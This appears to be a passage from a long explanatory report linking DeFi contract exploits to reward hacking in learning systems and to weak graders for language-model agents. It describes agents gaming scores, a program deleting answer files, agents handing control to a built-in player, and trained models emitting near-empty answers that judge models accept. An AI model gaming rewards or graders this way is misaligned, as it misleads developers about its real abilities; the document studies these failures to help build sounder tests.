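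Suppose a market's meter starts at 1,000. A user who joined at 1,000 and collects at 1,003 gets 3 points for each dollar deposited. Some users deposited before their market had a meter, so their recorded reading is 0. The contract has to replace that 0 with 1,000, or it will pay them for 1,000 unearned points per dollar.

An update on 29 September 2021 was supposed to allow separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. The new code replaced the missing reading only if the meter was above its starting value. In a market that had never paid rewards, the meter was still at its starting value, so the code left the 0 in place and paid out the whole 1,000. BlockSec traces the fault to this case, in which the two numbers were equal. Kurt Barry, a developer whom Rekt quotes, called it "a tragic case of '>' instead of '>='", which appeared in two places. The new code worked correctly in markets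 that had already paid rewards, because the meter there had moved above its starting value.

Compound's token holders, who vote on changes to the code, had approved the update by 729,781 votes to none. They couldn't reverse it quickly because every change took seven days to pass, according to the Tally Newsletter, which covers this kind of voting. Meanwhile, more COMP flowed into the faulty contract from a reserve. Within hours, one member proposed switching rewards off. That would have broken other services that collected COMP automatically for their users, and the member withdrew the proposal after the vote. A repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the update.

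According to the project's own mid-October figures in Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), users had wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP and returned 163,000 of them. Another 130,000 were still in the contract. The Tally Newsletter valued the missing tokens at around $60 million. Higher figures also circulated. The $160 million in Akin Gump's *DeFi $160 Million Coding Flaw* (2021), for example, is the amount the contract had made available, including tokens that nobody claimed.

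### Euler and the borrower who chose to default

Euler's loss of $197 million in March 2023 began with an attempt to fix a bug that affected empty markets. In 2022 an outside researcher reported that someone could steal from the first person to deposit in a new market, because the contract didn't set the share price properly before anyone had deposited. Euler Labs (2024), the company that developed the service, says that bug would probably have caused minimal losses.

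The company fixed the bug in July 2022. The fix worked for new markets but not for some existing ones, so the developers also added a function that let users correct the share price in those markets by donating tokens to Euler's reserves. The function didn't check that donors could still cover their debts afterwards. Euler Labs thinks nobody noticed the missing check because no sensible user would give away the collateral for their own loan.

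It mattered because Euler offered the collateral of a bad loan at a discount to whoever took over the debt. For example, someone who paid off $90 of debt might receive $100 of collateral. The discount normally costs Euler nothing because the borrower bears it, and Euler relies on borrowers trying to avoid default for that reason.

Euler's rule let the same person be both the borrower and the one collecting the discount, so one account's loss was the other's gain. The service also couldn't make a borrower's account pay a debt beyond its collateral, so other users bore the rest. The attacker donated enough to put their own loan into default, then collected a discount worth more than the donation had cost them.

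Some people run bots that watch for profitable transactions and copy them before they go through. One such bot copied the attacker's first transaction and took $8.8 million from Euler before the attacker took anything. Its owner wrote that this was an accident. The bot had copied the attacker's code so exactly that it could send the money only to an address the attacker controlled.

### Truebit's oversold tokens

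Some boundary errors have remained in live contracts for years. According to QuillAudits' *Truebit Hack*, Truebit, a service for running computations outside the blockchain, lost 8,535 ether (about $26.4 million) on 8 January 2026. A contract used a formula to set the price at which it sold Truebit's TRU token. For an extremely large purchase, a number in the calculation passed its upper limit and started again from zero, so the contract charged almost nothing.

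Newer versions of Solidity prevent this, but they don't protect a contract that is already running, because its code stays as the developers wrote it. The price of TRU fell by 99%, according to FinanceFeeds' *Overflow Error Blamed for Massive $26M Truebit Smart Contract Exploit*. People who had bought TRU at the normal price therefore lost nearly all the money they had spent on it, although the error affected only the sale of new tokens.

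### How far has code been law?

Some people in DeFi hold that "code is law", meaning that a contract owes whatever it pays, and nobody should go to court or ask for the money back. One decent reason for this view is that users can read the code before they commit money, but they can't know what the developers intended. Another is that if developers could reverse any payment they regretted, users would have to trust them, and smart contracts were meant to make that trust unnecessary.

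In 2016 someone used a flaw in the contract of The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, to take 3.6 million ether. Most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that moved the money back. A minority kept using the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

Compound's error is the fairest test of the principle, because the contract overpaid many people who had claimed their rewards without attacking it. The Tally Newsletter doubted whether the episode counted as a hack, or whether the recipients had a duty to return the tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, first threatened them with legal consequences. Users reacted angrily, and Fortune (2021) reports that he made a softer appeal two hours later.

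Recipients returned about 45% of the COMP they had wrongly claimed, though Akin Gump had presumed the loss could not be recovered. Token holders then considered a proposal to subtract the excess from what users had yet to collect and to record what the others owed. The contract would not be able to collect these debts, and the record had no other use at the time.

Euler's developers never treated the payout as legitimate. They offered to end their investigation if the attacker returned 90% of the money, and then announced a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest. They identified leads and negotiated for three weeks, with the help of the law firm Morrison Foerster (2023). The attacker eventually returned about $240 million, which was more than the original loss because the price of ether had risen. Euler Labs credits the return to pressure on the attacker, although it won't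 disclose all of its methods. The attacker may have been unusually easy to pressure, since Euler Labs describes them as anxious and inexperienced and says they apologised at length.

The people running some of the affected blockchains intervened in the Balancer attack. Rekt's *Balancer* describes how Berachain's validators, the operators who add new transactions to the chain, stopped the entire network about two hours into the attack, then changed its software to undo the damage to BEX. Validators on Polygon refused to process the attackers' transactions, and developers on Sonic froze the attackers' accounts.

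These efforts had mixed results. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* reports that the validators froze $1.4 million on Polygon, while the attackers got around the freeze on Sonic and moved $3.3 million away. The money on Berachain came back, but a friendly bot operator had intercepted it before the attackers could keep it. StakeWise had more success because it issued the stolen tokens and could destroy those in the attackers' accounts, which nobody can do with ether.

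In September 2026, an attacker drove up the price of a token about 300-fold and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. Cronos undid its last 10,961 blocks, which recovered $111.2 million, according to Rekt, a far higher recovery rate than Balancer's. But this also cancelled every other transaction in those blocks, including those of people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. The attacker had already moved another $9.19 million to other blockchains, which Cronos couldn't undo.

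Validators have gone further than restoring an earlier state and taken tokens back from an attacker who had won a vote under the written rules. *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* (White) describes a 2026 case in which someone spent $20,200 on enough voting tokens to take over two applications that held $9.5 million. Validators paused Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, for about 24 hours and moved 1.73 million of its tokens out of the attacker's account.

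In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg pushed up the price of a token and used the inflated price to borrow about $110 million from the exchange Mango Markets. He argued publicly that he had only used the exchange as designed. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the trial judge overturned the verdict in May 2025. The judge found that prosecutors had brought the manipulation charges in the wrong district and, on the fraud charge, hadn't proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to Mango Markets, which had no rule against what he did.

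The power traders in PJM made much the same argument, and two federal courts let FERC's cases against them go ahead. But the laws and markets were different. PJM has a tariff, a regulator and staff who monitor trades, so a trader's bid can more plausibly imply something about its purpose. A DeFi service that accepts anyone and publishes only code has less to support a claim that a user deceived it. The judge's reasoning in Eisenberg's case suggests that such services should write down what users may not do, even if the code can't enforce it.

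Balancer had done something similar for rescuers. Before the attack, its token holders had adopted a standard agreement that lets outsiders take money that is under attack if they return all of it. Rescuers who give their legal name and pass identity checks then receive a 10% reward. Three rescuers on the Arbitrum network never identified themselves and so gave up their reward on about $49,000. Xeonus and 0xDanko's proposal also requires people who lost money to accept terms releasing Balancer from any liability to get their share. Several users objected that Balancer should simply send the money back.

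The reward can't exceed $1 million per rescue, so a rescuer who returns $5 million gets 10%, but one who returns $100 million gets only 1%. Euler had offered its attacker 10% of $197 million without a cap. In September 2026, someone who had created unbacked tokens on the Liquid Network, a sidechain of Bitcoin, returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept about 598.5, or 15% of the total. Rekt reports that the two sides still disagree on whether that was a bounty or a theft.

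## How have learning systems collected reward without doing the task?

A reinforcement learning program can reach the same kinds of boundary cases as a person who reads a smart contract's code looking for flaws. The program usually can't see the formula that scores it and isn't searching for mistakes in it, but it makes a huge number of attempts and repeats whatever scored well.

### Finding an edge by trial and score

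At the start of training, the program, usually called an agent, acts more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm makes actions that were followed by high reward slightly more likely, while leaving enough randomness for the agent to keep producing new behaviour. The algorithm uses only the score, so a point from a scoring error has the same effect as a point from skilled play.

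Evolutionary algorithms work in a similar way on whole populations of candidate programs or designs. They score each candidate with a fitness function, which serves as the reward function, and copy the best ones with small random changes. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers an error that doubles its score, and the algorithm copies candidates in proportion to their scores. Unless that candidate's line is lost by chance early on, its descendants make up about half the population after ten generations.

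The number of attempts matters as much as the selection. If a sequence of actions comes up once in 100,000 attempts, a designer who watches fifty will almost certainly miss it, while an agent that makes a million will produce it about ten times. When a strange move scores well, the training algorithm makes it more likely, whereas a person might first ask why it scored so well.

### Rewards that an agent can collect again

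*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

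OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. That assumption is reasonable if a player can hit each target only once, because the next points are then always further along the course. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. A reviewer who read only the scoring rule would have missed the problem because it depended on the map.

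Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a research test in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army, had a similar source of repeatable reward. The designers rewarded them for reducing an enemy's health or shields, so they could collect more reward by letting shields grow back and attacking again. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy enemies whose shields could recover.

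Suppose an enemy has 80 points of health and 80 of shields, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Destroying it without letting its shields recover earns 160. If the agents strip the shields and let them recover five times before destroying it, they earn 560.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red, where meaningful rewards can be tens of thousands of actions apart. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent whenever the screen differed enough from every screen already stored. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

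Some repeatable gains come from bugs in the game itself. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, an evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert completed the first level in a particular sequence. The game then failed to move on to the next level, and the player kept gaining points as it wandered on blinking platforms. The highest known score for such systems rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The original game's developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

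### A bonus that no loop can collect

Designers often add small rewards for steps toward the goal, a practice called reward shaping, because the final reward is too rare to learn from. Without them, an agent that has never reached the goal gets the same score for every attempt and can't learn which attempts were better.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known failure of shaping. The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. The designers rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it could earn more by riding in circles than by arriving.

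The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer first gives every state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less.

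When γ is 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Suppose the agent goes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and back to s₀. Its bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The same happens in a loop of any length, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

For the bicycle, let the potential at each point be how many metres closer it is to the goal than the start is. The potential is 0 at A, the start, 4 at B and 7 at C. The table compares a bonus that rewards only progress with the potential-based bonus. The last column shows the value of each bonus at the start of the lap, using a discount factor of 0.9.

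| Move | Progress-only bonus | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 4 | 3.60 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.07 |
| C to A | 0 | −7 | −5.67 |
| Whole lap | 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the goal is 100 metres away and arriving earns another 50 points, riding straight there under the progress-only rule earns 150 points without discounting. Circling earns 154 points after 22 laps, and the total keeps growing. Under the potential-based rule, the ride back from C to A loses exactly the points that the first two moves earned.

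Over n moves, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the terms in between cancel as before. When γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the agent carries on, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonuses therefore change the total for every policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the policy that was best without them is still best with them.

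Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus guarantees that the best policy stays the same, unless the designer knows more about the task. A different bonus may work well in a particular task, but there will be some task in which it changes the best policy.

The same method would stop the agents from gaining extra reward by repeating the StarCraft loop. If the potential is minus the sum of the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agents gain 80 points for stripping the shields and lose 80 when the shields recover. With no discounting, destroying the enemy earns a total of 160 points, however many rounds the agents take.

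### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, the best policy for the original reward stays the best, even if that reward is wrong. Accounts of the reward in CoastRunners differ. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward added to the race, whereas OpenAI says that the game's own score came from hitting them. OpenAI's account is probably right, since it ran the experiment. If so, there was no sound original reward for a better bonus to preserve, and OpenAI would first have had to write a reward for finishing the race.

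The guarantee also requires a potential that depends only on the current state. Whidden's novelty bonus depended on which screens the agent had already seen, so the same view of the flowers could earn a bonus on one visit and nothing on the next.

The bonuses can also favor some endings over others. When γ is 1, they add up to the final potential minus the starting one. A bicycle that falls over at C would collect 7 points and one that falls over at A would collect none, even if the original reward treats all falls alike. Designers can avoid this by giving every ending the same potential.

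Even when a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, the agent may not find that policy. A poorly chosen potential can steer an agent away from good behaviour for a long time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the results with potential-based bonuses depended much less on the size of the bonus, which designers otherwise spend a lot of time tuning.

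OpenAI suggested that training agents on human demonstrations, or on people's judgments of their behaviour, could avoid some of the problem. A person watching the boat circle the lagoon would quickly have marked it down. But people can misjudge what they see. In another OpenAI experiment, people judged videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

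### Empty lists and forces of zero

Potential-based bonuses also don't correct a program that measures the result wrongly. Many of the older examples involve such measurement errors, and several involve the same empty and overflowing values that have caused losses in smart contracts.

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so it passed. A second test could have ruled out the empty list by checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input. Automatic graders of language models have passed empty answers for similar reasons.

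In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The test then had nothing to compare against and gave every candidate a perfect score. A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

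Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment failed at the other end of the range. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software sets how hard to brake the cable. A good solution had to stop the aircraft with little stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

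The simulator had the same type of overflow error as Truebit's contract. The evolved software braked so violently that the force value overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded no force and gave the software a perfect score for gentleness. Unlike Truebit's users, Feldt had a warning, because the results were far too good for such a hard problem. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and then checked the simulator's physics.

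A distance of zero can cause just as much trouble. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a search that scored each arrangement with the physicists' formula for the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physicists' model had allowed it. After a patch to the model, the search found another impossible arrangement, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

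In a 2024 experiment with NetHack, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon. It was credited with success in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods had managed. But the researchers found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which makes the player's character hallucinate. During a hallucination, the game displays every monster as a randomly chosen character that changes each turn. Sooner or later a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function, which checked the displayed symbol, recorded a success. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier algorithms had not found this strategy, possibly because they explored less well.

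### An agent rewarded for another agent's failure

Gu's trades with himself and the attack on Euler each relied on one person taking both sides of a transaction. Systems that train several agents can have the same weakness.

PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains two agents, an antagonist and a protagonist, alongside a third program that designs their tasks. The aim is to create tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't do yet, so the designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. If the antagonist scores 60 and the protagonist scores 50, the designer receives 10. The antagonist also gains from a wider gap, while the protagonist learns by closing it.

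The scheme assumes that both agents face an equally hard task. When its developers tried it on robots, they let the designer change a joint's resistance during an attempt. The designer appeared to distinguish between the two agents and apply much stronger forces to the protagonist. If this moves the scores to 95 and 5, the designer's reward rises from 10 to 90, although neither agent has learned anything useful. The developers never fully worked out how the designer told the agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agents may have visited different positions often enough to be identifiable.

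Making the designer fix the whole task in advance would probably help, because the designer could no longer adjust the forces according to which agent was present. But the reward would still favour any way of treating the agents differently.

### What happened after the first patch

The StarCraft agents also collected reward without fighting. They moved their units out of the area where the test controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in player, which was fairly good at the game, took over. The agents' rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. They changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in player could not take over.

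Dharna and colleagues say the agents did this after the designers had patched the shield reward. But Jakob Foerster, the researcher whose account they print, places it in the first experiments, which had no shaping reward, so the order is uncertain. Foerster's version is more useful to a designer because in it the agents found a way around the task even without a bonus for damage to lead them away from it.

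Fixing a flaw in a scoring rule can also introduce another. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground. Scores for some creatures rose nearly tenfold. These creatures were long poles with heavy blocks on top, and as they toppled head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air. Both rules worked for short creatures, and Krcah had not expected the search to produce tall ones.

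In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the playing area originally had no edge. The hiding team had a head start, so its agents picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Later the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls at certain angles so the seekers couldn't use them to climb in.

Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the new program separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He switched to random inputs like the ones they normally met. Some programs then only sometimes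 performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying speeds in the main population and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Repeated patching often succeeded. GenProg produced working repairs after its users tightened the tests, and the Pokémon agent needed only one change. But these stories don't show how many patches a typical task needs. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues asked specifically for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, so researchers whose first reward function worked had no reason to submit anything.

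### Is it a fault or a discovery?

Many researchers enjoy these results because they are informative as well as funny. Krakovna and colleagues call a loophole a good sign for a developer who wants to know how well an algorithm can maximise a score. Finding the bug can also be useful. Feldt's landing experiment led him to propose using evolution to test software, and his work helped start a field of research on the subject.

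Sometimes a result that looks like a bug turns out to be correct. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to a logic problem with fewer rules than seemed possible. He and his colleagues expected to find a scoring error, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn ran a program that designed experiments with entangled particles of light. He thought the equipment could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but the program found a design that produced ten. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, which nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. Other groups have since tested some of the predictions that followed.

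Lehman and colleagues distinguish legitimate solutions, which go beyond what the experimenter expected, from those that subvert the experimenter's intent or depend on a hidden bug. Dharna and colleagues put more weight on checking. In science, a surprising result has to survive proof, replication, experiment or expert scrutiny. Hodjat's exhaustive test is the clearest example of such a check. A result that only fooled the scoring program should fail at least one check, as the empty list would have as soon as somebody looked at it.

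A result can pass such a check and still be unacceptable. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained an agent to control the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland, and it held the plasma steady for two seconds. The physicists there had doubted that this was possible. But the agent had used coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No test of the stated goal would have found a fault, because the plasma was stable. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it successfully.

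Researchers can also judge nearly identical behaviours differently. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that had to find fast ways of walking for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. Its designers thought walking with no foot contact was impossible, but in simulation the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among the valid solutions. When a simulated humanoid later slid along on its hips with its feet off the ground, Dharna and colleagues classed it as exploiting weaknesses in the environment, and called the elbow walk a similar exploit. The six-legged robot's designers wanted a stock of gaits to fall back on when a leg broke, so a way of walking without feet was useful to them.

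## Why do automatic graders pass empty or trivial answers?

GenProg's empty list passed because another program checked it and no person looked at the output until later. Developers now score most language model agents this way. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and an agent is a language model that can also use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Training an agent involves far more attempts than anyone could read, so a grader, which is a program or another model, marks which attempts succeeded. If the grader accepts an empty answer, a published score may be too high, or training may teach the model to stop doing the task.

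### How a grader turns an attempt into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. For agents, each task comes with an environment, such as a copy of a software project or a company's database. The agent works in steps until it stops, and then the grader examines what it left behind.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assesses ten popular benchmarks and describes the usual grading methods. For code, the grader runs tests. For actions, it compares the final state of a database or website with the state the designers expected. For questions, it searches the reply for the right text or has a language model judge whether the reply is correct. In reinforcement learning, the verdict is also the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

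Any of these methods can treat the absence of an error as a success, as GenProg's test did. Logicians call a statement about every item in an empty list vacuously true.

Graders that compare states can fail in a similar way. They pass an agent if the state when it stops matches the state the designers expect. In most tasks the expected state differs from the starting state, so the agent has to change something. If the two are the same, an agent that stops immediately passes.

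### The airline customers who should be refused

τ-bench tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent receives the company's rules and tools for reading and changing its database. According to *τ-Bench*, the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with a goal state that the designers have annotated. For some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a particular piece of text.

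An advantage of this design is that two agents may reach the same booking through very different conversations, and the grader doesn't need to judge which conversation was better.

Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changes to the airline's cheapest tickets. In a task that Zhu and colleagues describe, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. Such tasks belong in the benchmark, because an agent that gives in to persistent customers would cost the airline money. But a correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task doesn't require any particular text in the reply.

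Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), while an agent using GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed 35%. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks. Daniel Kang, a co-author, reported in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025) that doing nothing also beat OpenAI's o3-mini.

The GPT-4o agent may still have been more useful than the do-nothing agent, which completed none of the 31 tasks that required some work. But if GPT-4o had left the database alone in all 19 of the other tasks, it would have scored at least 38%. It scored lower, so it must have made some changes that it should have refused to make.

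τ-bench also reports a measure called pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in every one of k attempts. The measure is meant to reward reliability, but it favours the do-nothing agent even more. Suppose a working agent has a 70% chance of passing each of 25 tasks and no chance on the other 25. It scores 35% on a single attempt. Over four attempts, its chance of passing one of the easier tasks every time is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so its score falls to 12%. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time and still scores 38%.

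Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with the entire contents of the database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks. It passed the same tasks as the do-nothing agent because it changed nothing in the database. It passed a few more because its reply contained the text that the grader checked for.

### What a patch has to do

Kang's group at the University of Illinois has released a patch for τ-bench. According to the group's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository that accompanies the paper, an agent that does nothing will no longer score as high as 38%. Several changes could achieve this, and each has a drawback.

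Removing the 19 tasks would reduce the do-nothing agent's score to zero. But an agent that grants every refund would then lose no points for doing so, and the benchmark would no longer test whether agents follow the rules.

The grader could instead require the agent to look up the ticket before it refuses. This catches an agent that does nothing, but not one that looks up every ticket and then refuses every customer. Requiring an explanation would better test whether the agent understood the rule. But a grader that searches for fixed wording will reject good explanations that are worded differently, and a model that reads the explanations can misjudge them.

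Another option is to pair each forbidden request with an almost identical allowed one, and to award a point only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses or always agrees then scores zero, but one that guesses at random still gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. Designers also have to write more tasks, and a single careless mistake loses the agent the point for the whole pair.

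A patch for the do-nothing agent would also not fix τ-bench's other faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a university project that evaluates agents, lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory rules. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that some tasks refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible. If the answer key still expects that action, an agent that correctly refuses will fail. The project now uses the other 26 tasks for its main results, but with so few, each one changes the score by almost 4 percentage points.

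The benchmark's maintainers have since released a version called τ³-bench. The *τ-Bench* release notes list more than 75 task fixes, some of which remove incorrect expected actions or clarify ambiguous instructions.

### Other tests that a trivial answer can pass

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes some questions that have no answer. The correct response to these is "N/A", and a language model judges the replies. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply, so an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the benchmark. The judge also accepted a wrong answer that wasn't empty, 45 minutes' walking plus 8 minutes' driving (53 minutes in total), for a journey that the answer key put at 63 minutes.

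In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The grader runs each program on random numbers and compares its output with that of a trusted program. For some tasks, the correct output is the same whatever the random numbers are. Zhu and colleagues give two examples, which fail for different reasons.

One task is to compute the mean of a softmax. The softmax function turns n numbers into n positive fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A program that counts the numbers and returns 1/n without using their values is correct, so it passes and no test could catch it. The fault is in the choice of task.

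The other task asks for relu(x − 2), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If the grader only tries values of x between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative and the right answer is always 0. A program that returns only zeros passes, although it would be wrong for x = 3, where the answer is 1. The designers could fix this grader by testing a wider range of numbers.

KernelBench's tests also varied the numbers in the input but never the input's shape or memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues added tests for such cases, they found the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

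Tests written by people can be just as narrow. In SWE-bench, agents repair real bugs in open-source software, and their repairs are graded with the project's own tests. In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values fails when some values are missing. The test deletes x and y from the same rows. One agent's repair removes missing values from each column separately and reports an error if the columns then have different lengths. This passes the test, but if x is missing in row 3 and y in row 7, both columns lose one value, the lengths match, and the function pairs the wrong values without warning.

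A grader may also look for evidence of success that an agent can produce without succeeding. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can attack websites with known security flaws. For one type of attack, its grader searched the database log for a certain command without checking whether the command had run. Zhu and colleagues report that this inflated agents' performance by 32.5%.

By April 2026, researchers were systematically looking for such weaknesses. A team at Berkeley built an agent that scored at or near 100% on six of eight prominent benchmarks without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

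### Model graders and answers with no content

Fixed tests don't suit questions whose answers can take many forms. A grader that looks for "1/2" will reject "0.5" unless somebody planned for it. So many developers give a language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and ask it whether the response is right. This should be easy, because the model only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem.

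Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they discovered a problem with this method when a training run collapsed. The model they were training had begun to give responses of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), consisting of stock phrases that introduce a worked solution but without the solution. The judge, a large open model called Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these responses correct.

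The trained model's normal answers probably began with similar phrases, so it only had to stop early. The run would have looked successful to anyone watching only the reward. The clearer warnings were a sudden drop in answer length and a sharp rise in a statistic that measures how far a model has moved from its starting point.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses, including single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges marked them correct. The average covers all responses and sets, and the last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one set.

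| Judge | Average accepted | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Newer models have replaced most of these judges, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern is still useful to anyone choosing a judge. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders on ordinary responses almost as well as GPT-4o did. They scored 0.88 and 0.90 respectively on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty responses more than four times as often as GPT-4o, which a developer who tested it only on ordinary responses would have missed.

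Testing near-empty responses on a single set of questions wouldn't have been enough either. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted only 0.7% of them on a set of general questions, but 28.2% on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. o1 accepted the fewest on the competition problems, at 0.4%, and the most on primary-school arithmetic, at 17.6%.

Whether a judge's error ruins a training run depends on how good the model already is. Suppose the model answers a fraction h of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts an empty response with probability f. If the judge makes no other mistakes, attempting every question earns h on average, and submitting only empty responses earns f. When f is 67%, a model that can solve half the questions earns more by submitting empty responses. The same model would lose most of its reward by doing so if f were 5%. But the model can also leave only some answers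 empty, so even a judge with a low error rate may train it to skip the problems it almost never solves.

### Repairing the judge

To fix this problem, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They had another model write a full solution to each question, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it wrong. They then trained new judges on the combined 180,000 examples.

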